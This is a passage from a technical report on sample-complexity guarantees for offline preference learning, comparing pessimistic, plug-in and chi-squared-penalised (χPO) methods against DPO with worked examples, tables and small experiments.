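The standard pessimism proof bounds the shortfall by twice the average width. If the average D² under π_β is 4, this bound is at most 4 times the margin. The fast bound is that number squared, then divided by β, so it is smaller exactly when the standard bound is below β. The table uses 100 candidate rewards, a 1% failure probability and the explicit margin from Zhao, Ji and colleagues.

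| Data points | Standard bound | Fast bound, β = 1 | Fast bound, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 6.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.082 | 0.0068 | 0.068 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0082 | 0.00007 | 0.0007 |

Both bounds apply to the same policy learned from the same data. At β = 0.1, the fast bound is too loose to be useful until there are several hundred thousand data points, and even at a million it is only slightly tighter than the standard one.

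The proof extends to comparisons because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the policy. The fitted reward therefore only needs to lie within the widths of the true reward after some such shift. The theorem for comparisons goes further, with a bound that uses the smaller of D² and C, where C is the largest ratio π_β(a)/π_ref(a). This is hard to reconcile with the algorithm, which subtracts a width proportional to D. The paper's conclusion lists the mismatch between D² and C as unresolved.

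### The lower bound in C

Zhao, Ji and colleagues also prove that the coverage factor itself is necessary. For any C between 2 and exp(1/(4β)), there are problems on which every algorithm needs at least order

C log N · min{1/(βε), 1/ε²}

data points once ε is small enough.

The construction has S prompts with two responses each. The reference model gives one response with probability 1/C, and this rare response has a reward of 0.5 + δ or 0.5 − δ, with the sign unknown and independent across prompts. The common response has a reward of 0.5 − β ln(C − 1), which makes the two responses almost equally likely under π_β. The learner has to infer each prompt's sign from about n/(SC) observations of the rare response, which it can't do reliably when δ is of order √(SC/n).

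For example, suppose a prompt has C = 10, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. In 10,000 data points, the rare response appears about 1,000 times, and with rewards of 0 or 1 its average has a standard error of 0.016. This is larger than δ, so the learner can't reliably tell the sign. The optimal policy gives the rare response 52.5% or 47.5% of the time, depending on the sign, so a learner that splits evenly loses only 0.000125. If β were 0.001, with the common reward adjusted to match, the optimal policy would almost always give the better response, and an even split would lose 0.0043, about 34 times as much.

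The loss from not knowing the sign is about δ²/β when δ is much smaller than β, and about δ when δ is much larger. Substituting δ = √(SC/n) gives SC/(βn) in the first case and √(SC/n) in the second. S equals log N up to a constant factor, because there are N = 2^S possible reward functions.

The upper and lower bounds still differ in how they measure coverage. The difference is largest for a table of S prompts and A responses. There, the general upper bound on the shortfall is of order S²A²C/(βn), while the lower bound from the construction with two responses is only of order SC/(βn). For 100 prompts with 10 responses each, the two differ by a factor of 10,000.

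### The exact rate for tables

Ji and colleagues close this gap for tables, up to logarithmic factors. They use the same pessimistic algorithm but set each width from the number of times its own entry appears in the data. The squared width is then about D²(x, a)/n, apart from logarithms, without the extra factor of log N. Since the average of D² for a table is at most SAC, the fast bound is

SAC/(βn).

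The standard proof, which averages the width and not its square, gives √(SAC/n) for the same algorithm. Both hold at every β, and the smaller one is the guarantee. They are equal at β = √(SAC/n). With SAC = 100 and n = 10,000, this happens at β = 0.1. Constants and logarithms aside, the two are:

| Penalty weight β | SAC/(βn) | √(SAC/n) | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.033 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
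| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With four times as much data, the guarantee at β = 0.2 would fall to a quarter of its value, 0.0125, but the guarantee at β = 0.01 would only halve, to 0.05. For a fixed β, the learning rate is slow at first and becomes fast once n passes about SAC/β², which is 10,000 data points at β = 0.1 and a million at β = 0.01.

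Ji and colleagues prove lower bounds that match both expressions, provided that C is at most exponential in 1/β and the dataset is large compared with SAC. For the fast rate, β must also be below about 0.36. The two theorems leave a band of sample sizes around the switch uncovered. Less data can't help a learner, so the lower bound at the top of the band, where the shortfall is of order β, applies throughout it.

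### Why tied responses complicate the weak-penalty bound

When the penalty is strong, the lower bound comes from many small mistakes. Suppose A responses are equally likely under π_ref and about half have rewards slightly above or below 1/2. Each response has about n/A observations, so a difference of order √(A/n) is too small to detect. Each wrong guess lowers the objective by about 1/(βn), so roughly A wrong guesses lower it by A/(βn) in total.

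With a weak penalty, the learner only has to find one good response, so these losses no longer add up. The usual proof compares two problems that differ only in the reward of one response, which is the unique best response in one of the problems. If all A responses are equally likely under π_ref, that response has probability 1/A, so C = A. The proof then gives a lower bound of √(A/n), which equals √(C/n). Since C already accounts for the number of responses, the lower bound doesn't contain the additional factor of √A that appears in the upper bound.

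That factor requires a problem with many responses but a small C, so many responses must tie for best. As β goes to zero, π_β spreads over all the tied responses in proportion to π_ref. If π_ref gives all A responses equal probability and K of them are worse, C is A/(A − K). For example, with 90 responses, C is 3 if 60 are worse and 90 if only one is best.

But ties also make the learner's task easier, because it can choose any of the 30 best responses. If one of them becomes worse, a learner that chose one of the other 29 loses nothing. So comparing two problems that differ in one response no longer proves that the learner must do badly on at least one of the problems.

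Ji and colleagues instead consider every choice of K bad responses among the A responses, and pair up problems that differ by swapping one good response with one bad one. The two problems in a pair produce almost the same data, so the learner must choose a swapped response about as often when it is bad as when it is good. Counting over all pairs shows that, in at least one problem, the learner chooses a bad response with probability at least of order K/A. Each such choice adds about √(A/n) to the loss, so the expected loss is at least of order K/√(An).

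The factor K makes the bound larger when there are many worse responses, but C grows when there are too few good ones. The best trade-off is K = 2A/3, where the bound is of order √(A/n) and C is only 3. Adding more prompts then gives the factor of S, and making the good responses rarer under π_ref gives the factor of C. When the responses are equally likely and there is no penalty, choosing the response with the highest average reward achieves K/√(An) up to logarithms, so this step of the argument is tight.

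### Simulations and a test on handwritten digits

Zhao, Ji and colleagues tested the pessimistic algorithm on a two-response problem from their lower bound, using two reference policies. They averaged 100 runs at each sample size n and fitted a line to the logarithm of the shortfall against the logarithm of n. A rate of 1/n corresponds to a slope of −1, and they report that the fitted slopes agree with this under both policies.

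A second simulation had 100 responses, each with 20 random features, and a linear reward. It compared three reference policies. The first chose uniformly from all the responses. The second chose uniformly 10% of the time and otherwise picked from the four worst responses. The third chose uniformly 5% of the time and otherwise picked from the 20 worst. The gaps between the three curves persisted as the data grew, as expected if a coverage factor multiplies 1/n.

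The third test used MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Each image was a prompt, and the ten digits were the possible responses. A classifier turned the image into ten numbers, which were combined with the choice of digit to give 100 features. One reference policy picked a digit uniformly at random, while the other did so half the time and answered 0 the rest. The choice of reference policy mattered considerably at small sample sizes, but its effect vanished as the data grew.

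Zhao, Ji and colleagues call the MNIST result consistent with their theory, but it is weaker evidence for the coverage factor than the linear simulation, because a factor that multiplies the whole error should persist. The test could show only a modest effect in any case, because every digit has a probability of at least 10% under the first reference policy and at least 5% under the second, which limits C to at most 10 and 20 respectively.

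### Converting the guarantee to the plain objective

The fast rate disappears when the goal is plain reward, because the conversion adds the comparison policy's own penalty, β KL(π‖π_ref), to the bound. Write κ for that KL divergence. With the fast bound for tables, the plain shortfall is at most

SAC/(βn) + βκ.

Increasing β shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. If C stays fixed, the sum is smallest at β = √(SAC/(κn)), where the two terms are equal. Their sum is then 2√(κ·SAC/n), so the rate is again 1/√n.

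Suppose SAC = 100, n = 10,000, and the comparison policy always gives a response that π_ref gives 10% of the time, so κ = ln 10 ≈ 2.3. The bound is smallest at β = 0.066, where it is 0.30. For β below 0.1, the standard bound is smaller, and using it instead reduces the total to 0.25. Lowering β further would bring the total closer to 0.1, but the rate would still be 1/√n.

However, C measures the coverage of π_β, which changes with β. For rewards between 0 and 1, C can grow as fast as exp(1/β). Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of one in a million, while every other response has a reward of 0.

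| Penalty weight β | C |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 28 |
| 0.1 | about 21,600 |
| 0.05 | about 998,000 |

C stops growing at a million, because no policy can give a response more than 100% of the time. Until then, lowering β reduces the bias but makes the learning problem much harder. While C is close to exp(1/β), the bound √(SAC/n) is below 1 only if β exceeds 1/ln(n/(SA)). With SA = 10, β must be above 0.14 for 10,000 data points and above 0.06 for 100 million. The bias therefore falls only logarithmically with the amount of data, and the 1/√n rate returns only after C has stopped growing.

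If plain reward is the goal, the standard pessimism proof gives a better guarantee because it depends on the coverage of the comparison policy rather than that of π_β. In the four-response example of Huang and colleagues with n = 100, the policy that always gives the safe response has a largest ratio of 2. The penalised optimum at β = 0.1 gives the good but rare response about 60% of the time, so its C is 119. A guarantee relative to the safe response shouldn't depend on how well the data cover the rare one, but the conversion introduces that dependence.

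## Guarantees under a KL penalty without pessimism

A pessimistic learner reaches the 1/n rate under coverage of the optimal policy alone, but it needs a valid confidence width for every response. Many alignment pipelines omit these widths and optimise the fitted reward directly. Wu and colleagues prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that this plug-in method also has a 1/n rate on the penalised objective, but with a factor that grows exponentially as β shrinks.

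### A fast rate for the plug-in method

Wu and colleagues assume Bradley–Terry labels, rewards between 0 and 1, and N candidate rewards that include the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the plug-in policy's shortfall on the penalised objective is at most ε once

n ≥ (6/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · C_ref · log(N/δ)/ε.

Here C_ref is the largest ratio, over pairs of responses, of a pair's probability under π_ref to its probability in the data. It equals 1 when π_ref generated the data. (The printed definition uses frequencies in the dataset itself, which would make C_ref infinite whenever a possible response is missing, so the sampling distribution is presumably what it means.)

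Wu and colleagues call this condition single-policy coverage, but the policy that must be covered is π_ref, not the optimal policy. Covering π_ref is enough because, with rewards between 0 and 1, the KL penalty caps π/π_ref at exp(1/β) for every policy π the method can output. The method therefore still relies on all-policy coverage, which follows from the penalty once the data cover π_ref.

The previous section's argument turns this cap into a fast rate. The shortfall is at most 1/β times the variance of the reward error under some policy on the path from π_β to π̂. Every policy on that path obeys the cap, so the variance is at most exp(1/β) times the variance under π_ref, which is s²/2. This gives

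J_β(π_β) − J_β(π̂) ≤ exp(1/β) · s²/(2β).

With s² = 0.0001, the bound is 0.00014 at β = 1 and 0.0007 at β = 0.5, compared with 0.033 and 0.054 from the two-term bound. At β = 0.1, the same bound is 11, which is useless because the shortfall can't exceed 2.

This derivation has exp(1/β) where the published theorem has exp(2/β). We would get the larger factor by applying the cap to both responses in a pair instead of one. Ji and colleagues also list the result with exp(1/β). The difference matters a lot at small β, as the table shows for 100 candidates, a 1% failure probability and ε = 0.01. The last column uses the earlier maximum-likelihood bound on s².

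| Penalty weight β | exp(1/β) | Comparisons, published theorem | Comparisons, single factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 111,000 | 65,000 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.6 million | 350,000 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 73 trillion | 5 billion |

The paper's experiments simulate online learning, where people judge new responses as training proceeds, and don't test these numbers. They use six possible responses and β = 1. Plug-in learning did about as well as methods that add a bonus for uncertainty, though its cumulative losses were slightly higher. At β = 1 the cap is only 2.7, so the experiments could hardly have shown a large loss from omitting confidence bounds.

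### How much data pessimism saves

For a table of S prompts and A responses, the logarithm of the number of candidates is about S·A. The plug-in bound is then of order S·A·exp(1/β)/(βn), while the pessimistic bound is S·A·C/(βn), where C is the largest ratio π_β/π_ref. Because π_β is subject to the same cap, C is at most exp(1/β), and it can be far smaller. C also can't exceed 1/p if π_ref gives each prompt's best response probability at least p.

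In the next table, the best response has a reward of 1 and all others have 0.

| Penalty weight β | exp(1/β) | C, best response has probability 10% | C, best response has probability one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 10 | 21,600 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 10 | 998,000 |

At β = 0.5, pessimism reduces the number of samples required by less than half in the third column and hardly at all in the last. A developer could reasonably leave it out, since the constants in these theorems are uncertain by more than that. At β = 0.1, pessimism reduces the number by a factor of 2,200 if the best response is common, but hardly at all if the best response is one in a million. Any learner needs a lot of data when the best response is that rare, because the optimal policy depends on a response that the data barely contain.

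Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. A small example shows that the offline plug-in method can't avoid it in the worst case. Suppose every response to a prompt is equally good, so that π_β = π_ref and C = 1. Of two candidate rewards, the correct one gives 0 to every response, and the wrong one differs only in giving 1 to a single response with reference probability 1/(2n).

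In n comparisons, the rare response appears once on average. If it appears exactly once, it wins with probability 1/2. Maximum likelihood then picks the wrong candidate, because that candidate gave the observed label a probability of 73% and the correct one gave it 50%. Including cases where the response appears more than once, the learner picks the wrong candidate about 27% of the time. When it does, it gives the rare response with probability about exp(1/β)/(2n), and its shortfall is about (1 − β) times that probability.

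At β = 0.1 and a million comparisons, the shortfall in those cases is about 0.01. Reducing it to 0.001 would take about 10 million comparisons. The number needed for a shortfall of ε grows like exp(1/β)/ε, even though the data cover the optimal policy perfectly. A learner that maximises its worst-case advantage over π_ref, minus the KL penalty, returns π_ref and has no shortfall as long as the correct candidate stays in its confidence set.

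When the goal is plain reward, β has to shrink with the target accuracy, and the gap becomes one between exponential and polynomial growth in 1/ε. Suppose the comparison policy always gives a response that π_ref gives 10% of the time. The conversion from the penalised objective then requires β = ε/ln 10, so exp(1/β) = 10^(1/ε), which is 10^10 at ε = 0.1 and 10^20 at ε = 0.05. If that response is the best one, C never exceeds 10, so the pessimistic requirement stays polynomial in 1/ε.

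However, pessimism doesn't always have the better published bound. For general reward classes, the pessimistic bound replaces C with the average of D² under the optimal policy, which can be as large as S·A·C. With 100 prompts, 10 responses per prompt and β = 1, this average could be 2,700, while the plug-in factor is 2.7. The pessimistic factor can be larger because pointwise widths have to hold for every response at once, while the plug-in proof needs only the average error. In the tabular setting, the sharper analysis by Ji and colleagues removes this disadvantage.

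The exponential factors are much larger in problems with several steps. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* analyses a method that estimates the long-run value of each action, first without pessimism and then with it. Adding pessimism removes a factor of exp(H(H + 1)/β) from the bound, where H is the number of steps. For five steps at β = 1, that factor is about 10^13. Both bounds are upper bounds, so comparing them doesn't prove that the algorithm without pessimism needs so much data. The paper also notes that extra structure can remove the explicit exponential without pessimism.

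*Beyond Pessimism* (2026) extends the question to games. Zhao and colleagues show that some divergences other than KL need no coverage condition.

### Judging only the top-ranked response

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, offers another explanation of why plug-in methods do well, using a different measure of error. The measure ignores the learned policy's probabilities and depends only on which response the fitted reward ranks first. It is the true reward of the best response minus that of the top-ranked one, averaged over prompts. Kang calls it temperature-zero regret because the closed-form policy puts all its probability on the top-ranked response as β goes to zero. In this report's terms, it is the shortfall of that deterministic policy on the plain objective.

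Kang argues for the criterion on the grounds that deployed systems often use a reward model to rank or select outputs. Such a system does not need the exact probabilities of the responses it rejects. In the two-response example at β = 1, if the fitted reward gap is 0.5 instead of the true 1, the learned policy gives the better response 62% of the time instead of 73%, which lowers the penalised objective by 0.028. The ranking is still correct, so the temperature-zero regret is zero.

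The theorem needs the true reward to be among the candidates, together with two further conditions:

- **Compactness.** A finite number of candidate rewards must be enough to approximate the whole class to any given tolerance, on every prompt and every response that π_ref can produce, and the class must contain its own limits. Each reward must also vary continuously with the response.
- **A uniform margin.** For every candidate reward, and not just the true one, the best response must be unique and must beat all others by at least some fixed Δ on essentially every prompt.

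Under these conditions, with n comparisons of responses from π_ref, the expected temperature-zero regret is at most

2·G·N₀·exp(−cn), where c = g²/(128(log 2 + 2B)²).

G is the largest possible loss from a wrong choice, and B bounds the rewards after subtracting their average under π_ref. The important constant is g, the smallest amount by which a candidate that ranks a wrong response first exceeds the truth in expected log-loss on pairs from π_ref. N₀ is the number of functions needed to approximate the class to within g/32. For a fixed class, reaching a regret of ε therefore takes only about log(1/ε) comparisons.

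The proof first shows that two rewards which differ by less than Δ/2 everywhere must rank the same response first. By compactness, there are then only finitely many ways to choose the top response, so the regret is either zero or at least some fixed positive amount. A candidate with positive regret must also fit worse by at least g. Maximum likelihood picks such a candidate only if the average loss in the sample is off by about g/2 or more, and the probability of that falls exponentially with n.

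This is consistent with the 1/√n lower bounds for the plain objective, because a fixed margin excludes the constructions used to prove them. In those constructions, the reward gap shrinks as the dataset grows, so there is never enough data to determine reliably which response is better.

### How restrictive the margin is

Requiring every candidate reward to satisfy the margin condition is a severe restriction. If one candidate reward is gradually changed into another that ranks a different response first, the two responses must tie at some point, and the tied reward violates the margin. So if the class contains all the intermediate rewards, its members must agree on the best response to essentially every prompt, which leaves nothing to learn. This applies to linear rewards whose weights can lie anywhere in a box or a ball. The theorem is informative only for classes with gaps, such as a finite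 list of candidates.

Kang defends the margin by arguing that people can't reliably tell apart responses of nearly equal quality. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, adds that annotators often disagree about close pairs, and suggests treating imperceptible differences as no difference. But this would create ties, and the condition requires a unique best response. It is a better argument for disregarding losses smaller than Δ, which would be a weaker guarantee than regret falling exponentially to zero. (The second paper extends the log(1/ε) result to rewards that differ between users. It requires users varied enough to reveal every feature of a response that could change which one is best.)

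A margin for the true reward alone can be enough if the fitted reward is accurate everywhere. For linear rewards with d features, the confidence set of Zhu and colleagues bounds the error in the difference between any two responses. The top-ranked response is correct once this error is below Δ for every comparison with the best response, which takes a number of samples of order

(coverage term)² · (d + log(1/δ))/Δ²,

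for a fixed reward range. The coverage term is the one from their guarantee, at its largest over all differences between the best response and another. The failure probability δ appears only inside a logarithm, so the expected regret again falls exponentially. This version allows intermediate rewards, and it shows openly that the rate depends on coverage.

It may also explain why Kang's simulation worked. The prompts were lists of five numbers, with six possible responses and a linear reward with 25 weights. Kang searched random problems for one where the best response led by at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts, and found one on the 47th try, with a smallest lead of 0.27. The fitted class included a reward of zero for everything, so the class didn't satisfy the uniform margin, as Kang acknowledges.

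The simulation drew pairs uniformly from the six responses, fitted the reward, and averaged the regret over 200 repetitions. Between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve explained 87.5% of the variation in the logarithm of the regret, and a 1/n curve explained 65.6%. That supports the predicted shape, but the task was easy. The fitted exponential already gives a regret near 0.0001 at 100 comparisons, when the average lead of the best response was 1.9. Every response also had a reference probability of one in six, so the simulation didn't test cases where the best response is rare.

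### A best response that the data do not contain

Suppose a common response has a known reward of 0.5, and one other response has a reference probability of one in a million. One candidate reward function gives the rare response 1 and the other gives it 0. Both candidates have a margin of 0.5, and a class of two functions is compact, so the theorem applies.

A dataset of 100,000 comparisons contains 200,000 responses. The probability that the rare response is missing from all of them is 0.999999^200,000, or about 82%. When it is missing, the candidates tie, as in the four-response example of Huang and colleagues, and a wrong guess loses 0.5.

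The theorem remains true because g shrinks as the response becomes rarer. The candidates make different predictions only for pairs that contain the rare response, about two in a million, so g is about 2.4 × 10^(−7). Since c contains g², it is about 1.6 × 10^(−16), and the bound stays above 0.5, the largest possible loss, until there are about 8 × 10^15 comparisons. Much of that number comes from looseness in the proof. The earlier maximum-likelihood argument shows that about 76 million comparisons bring the chance of a mistake below 1%. That is still hundreds of times more than 100,000, and the number needed grows in inverse proportion to the response's probability.

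g need not be small if the reward class generalises from common responses to rare ones. In the earlier example of correct and clear responses, comparisons between common responses are enough to rule out a candidate with the wrong weights. An exponential rate with a usable constant therefore depends on whether the rewards of common responses determine those of rare ones.

The systems that motivate the criterion have an easier task than the one in the theorem. Temperature-zero regret takes the top-ranked response from everything π_ref could produce, which for a language model means practically every string, including those whose fitted reward is high only by error. A system that samples 100 responses from π_ref and keeps the highest-scoring one would draw a one-in-a-million response about once in 10,000 prompts. It therefore mostly needs to rank typical responses correctly, and data on those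 are plentiful. However, it will also rarely find the rare best response that the criterion uses as its benchmark.

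## Chi-squared and other divergences as the penalty

The plug-in bounds under a KL penalty contain exp(R/β) because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of π/π_ref. Other divergences grow faster, such as the chi-squared divergence, which grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient C^π.

### A penalty that keeps up with the reward error

The chi-squared divergence, with the scaling that Huang and colleagues use, is

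D(π) = ½ Σ π_ref(a) (π(a)/π_ref(a) − 1)².

Expanding the square gives Σ π(a)²/π_ref(a) − 2 Σ π(a) + Σ π_ref(a). The first sum is C^π, the average ratio, and each of the other two sums is 1. Therefore

C^π = 1 + 2D(π).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average reward error under π is at most √(C^π · s²). This bound grows with the square root of C^π, while the penalty βD(π) grows linearly with C^π, so the penalty exceeds the bound once C^π is large enough. The next table shows this for policies that always give one response, with s² = 0.0001 and β = 0.001.

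| Probability of the response under π_ref | C^π | Bound on the reward error | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 400 | 400 | 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.009 | 5 |

A larger β would raise both penalties, but the KL penalty would still fall behind the error bound for a rare enough response.

Huang and colleagues took the idea from a 2024 paper on contextual bandits by Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins. The penalty in that paper is the average of 1/π_ref(a) under π, which is unsuitable for language models because it equals the number of possible responses even when π = π_ref, whereas C^π equals 1 in that case.

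### Why χPO needs a KL term as well

The method of Huang and colleagues, χPO (chi-squared preference optimisation), is a version of DPO. DPO works because the ratios π/π_ref of the optimal policy reveal the reward gaps between responses. A pure chi-squared penalty breaks this link. Its optimal policy is

π(a) = π_ref(a) · max{0, (r(a) − λ)/β},

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Every response with a reward below λ gets a probability of exactly zero, whether its reward is slightly below λ or far below it.

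In the earlier example of two equally likely responses with rewards 1 and 0, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 always gives the better response, so the two ratios are 2 and 0. These ratios imply a reward gap of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, the largest that any policy could imply here. That gap corresponds to a win rate of 55%, but the judges prefer the better response 73% of the time, so a DPO-style fit could never match their labels.

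Huang and colleagues therefore subtract both penalties, βD(π) and β KL(π‖π_ref). The slope of the KL penalty is infinite at zero probability, so the optimal policy keeps every response that π_ref can produce. Write z for π(a)/π_ref(a). Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

r(a) = β(z + log z) + a constant for the prompt.

The z comes from the chi-squared penalty and the log z from the KL penalty. The constant cancels when two responses are compared, as it does in DPO, which leaves

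P(a beats b) = σ( βφ(z_a) − βφ(z_b) ), where φ(z) = z + log z.

χPO finds the policy that maximises the likelihood of the labels under this formula, after clipping the difference inside σ to lie between −2R and 2R. Apart from the clipping, the only change from DPO is that φ(z) replaces log z. The KL term is there only to make the substitution valid. Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantee with the KL term multiplied by any positive weight up to 1.

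For common responses, the new formula makes little difference. In the two-response example at β = 0.1, the optimal odds of the better response are about 3,000 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1, but its probability exceeds 99.9% in both cases. The change matters for rare responses. When the ratio z is large, z is much larger than log z, so the ratio grows roughly linearly with r/β instead of exponentially.

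The formula gives an exact cap of 1 + R/β on z. The ratios average 1 under π_ref, so at least one response has z ≤ 1 and φ(z) ≤ 1. Rewards differ by at most R, so φ(z) is at most 1 + R/β for every response, and so is z when z > 1. For R = 1, the cap is 11 at β = 0.1 and 101 at β = 0.01. Under a KL penalty, the corresponding caps are 22,000 and about 10^43.

### The guarantee for χPO

The theorem of Huang and colleagues concerns the plain objective. It assumes that π_ref generated the response pairs and that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and R, where R is at least 1. The policy class, of size N, must contain the optimal policy for the combined penalty at the chosen β. Finally, no policy in the class may imply a reward gap larger than some V, which is at least R. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall from every comparison policy π is then at most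 a constant times

V e^(2R) √(C^π log(N/δ)/n) + βC^π + V² e^(4R) log(N/δ)/(βn).

The proof starts from the learned policy's implied reward, r̂(a) = βφ(π̂(a)/π_ref(a)). By the derivation above, π̂ is exactly the policy that maximises the penalised objective for r̂. The comparison policy therefore can't score higher on that objective, so the plain shortfall is at most the sum of two parts:

- the error of r̂ on the comparison policy, plus that policy's penalty
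- the error of r̂ on the learned policy, minus that policy's penalty

We can bound both parts with explicit constants. The comparison policy's chi-squared penalty is β(C^π − 1)/2 and its KL penalty is at most β(C^π − 1), so the first part is at most √(C^π · s²) + 1.5β(C^π − 1).

For the learned policy, the KL penalty only helps, so we can drop it. The second part is then at most

√(C^π̂ · s²) − β(C^π̂ − 1)/2.

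A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so √(C^π̂ · s²) is at most βC^π̂/2 + s²/(2β). The terms containing C^π̂ cancel, and the second part is at most s²/(2β) + β/2, however badly the data cover the learned policy. Adding the two parts gives

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ √(C^π · s²) + 1.5βC^π + s²/(2β).

The middle term is the bias, the performance lost to the penalty when the learner could have matched a good policy. The last term is the overoptimisation error, of order 1/(βn). For C^π = 4 and s² = 0.0001, the bound is 0.62 at β = 0.1, where bias dominates, 0.52 at β = 0.0001, where overoptimisation dominates, and 0.055 at β = 0.003.

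Setting β = √(s²/(3C^π)) minimizes the bound, at about 2.7 √(C^π · s²). For a fixed reward range, the number of comparisons needed is then of order C^π log(N/δ)/ε². This is the same single-policy guarantee that explicit confidence widths provide, without computing them.

The cap on the ratios isn't enough to explain this result. Every policy χPO can return has a ratio of at most about R/β, and substituting that into the two-term bound for plug-in methods would give an error of about √(Rs²/β) on the learned policy. Balancing this error against the bias gives a shortfall that shrinks only like n^(−1/3).

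### Choosing β without knowing the coverage

The best β depends on the coverage coefficient of the policy we want to compete with, and we don't know which well-covered policy is good before learning the reward. Huang and colleagues prove that, when the policies come from a class of rewards, some β gives the better rate against all comparison policies at once. But this β depends on the policies' true values, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from data.

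The fallback is to make β proportional to the statistical error s alone. With β = s, the bound above becomes s(√C^π + 1.5C^π + 0.5). The dominant term now contains C^π instead of its square root, so the required data grow like (C^π)²/ε². For s² = 0.0001, the bound rises from 0.055 to 0.085 when C^π = 4, and from 0.27 to 1.6 when C^π = 100. A bound of 1.6 is useless for rewards between 0 and 1.

The constant V can also be a problem, because a language model may imply reward gaps far larger than any real ones and checking every pair of responses is impractical. Huang and colleagues avoid V with a two-stage version that first fits a bounded reward and then optimises it under a chi-squared penalty. They replace π/π_ref with π/(π_ref + ηπ), where η is a small smoothing constant. This caps the ratio at 1/η to keep rare, enormous values from dominating the estimated penalty. The second stage needs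 only unlabelled prompts, which are easy to obtain.

The assumption that π_ref generated the data is harder to remove. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that developers often train small models on responses from larger proprietary ones. UltraFeedback, for example, includes responses from GPT-4. In such cases, the reward error depends on how often the data contain a response, while the penalty depends on how often π_ref gives it. If π_ref gives a response 10% of the time but the data never contain it, the chi-squared penalty for using it is small even though nothing is known about its reward.

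Barla and colleagues propose PEPO, a different form of pessimism that trains several DPO-style policies on separate parts of the dataset. PEPO favours responses on which the policies agree by using the lowest probability that any of them assigns, after adjusting for each policy's baseline. In the tabular setting, they prove a guarantee that requires only single-policy coverage and doesn't require knowing the data distribution.

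### The four responses again

In the four-response example of Huang and colleagues, the data contain neither rare response and the fit gives the bad one a reward of 1. The χPO policy has no simple closed form, but we can find it numerically by adjusting the constant until the probabilities sum to 1. For n = 100 and β = 0.1:

| Response | π_ref | KL-penalised policy | χPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|
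| Safe | 50% | 40% | 93.4% |
| Good but rare | 0.5% | under 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Bad and rare | 0.5% | 60% | 2.9% |
| Filler | 49% | 0.3% | 3.7% |

Both policies use the same wrong reward. The χPO policy earns 0.467, which is 0.033 less than always giving the safe response, while the KL-penalised policy loses 0.30. The average ratio C^π̂ falls from 71 to 1.9.

The example also shows how DPO training can lower the probability of responses the judges preferred, a known complaint about the method. Under the KL penalty, the safe response's probability falls from 50% to 40% because some of it shifts to the rare response, whereas under χPO it rises.

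The advantage depends on β, as the losses relative to the safe response show:

| Penalty weight β | Loss with a KL penalty | Loss with χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 1/ln n ≈ 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

At the two largest values of β, χPO does slightly worse because it adds a second penalty to DPO's. But it also makes a much smaller β safe. At n = 10,000, χPO with β = 1/√n = 0.01 loses about 0.001, compared with about 0.01 for the KL penalty near its best setting. The theorem also gives χPO a 1/√n rate on the two-prompt construction, where no choice of β gives the KL penalty that rate.

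### The summarisation test

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with judged summaries. They started from a fine-tuned summarisation model, Pythia-1b, which has about a billion parameters, and trained it on 92,900 comparisons. They used GPT-4o to compare the trained model's summaries of 512 posts with the summaries in the fine-tuning dataset. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three training runs.

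| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

The test is evidence that χPO is more robust than DPO to a weak penalty, since it avoids the collapse seen in DPO. At the standard setting in the first row, where both methods get their best results, they are indistinguishable, so the test gives no evidence that χPO produces better summaries than well-tuned DPO.

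Some of that robustness is expected, because the same β means a stronger total penalty in χPO. Huang and colleagues also tuned χPO in a way they didn't tune DPO. Training was sometimes unstable with the ratio z in the loss, so they searched over versions that could replace z with z^(1/4) and reduce the weight on log z. Judging by their list of settings, only the run with β = 0.05 and two passes used the full chi-squared term, and the other five used the weaker term. They say a guarantee with a slower rate holds for the weaker term, but they don't write out the proof.

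Response length may explain the difficulty. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the optimal χPO policy can make a response at most 21 times as likely as π_ref does, which is an average increase of only about 3% per token over a 100-token summary. Using z^(1/4) raises the cap to 21⁴, or about 194,000.

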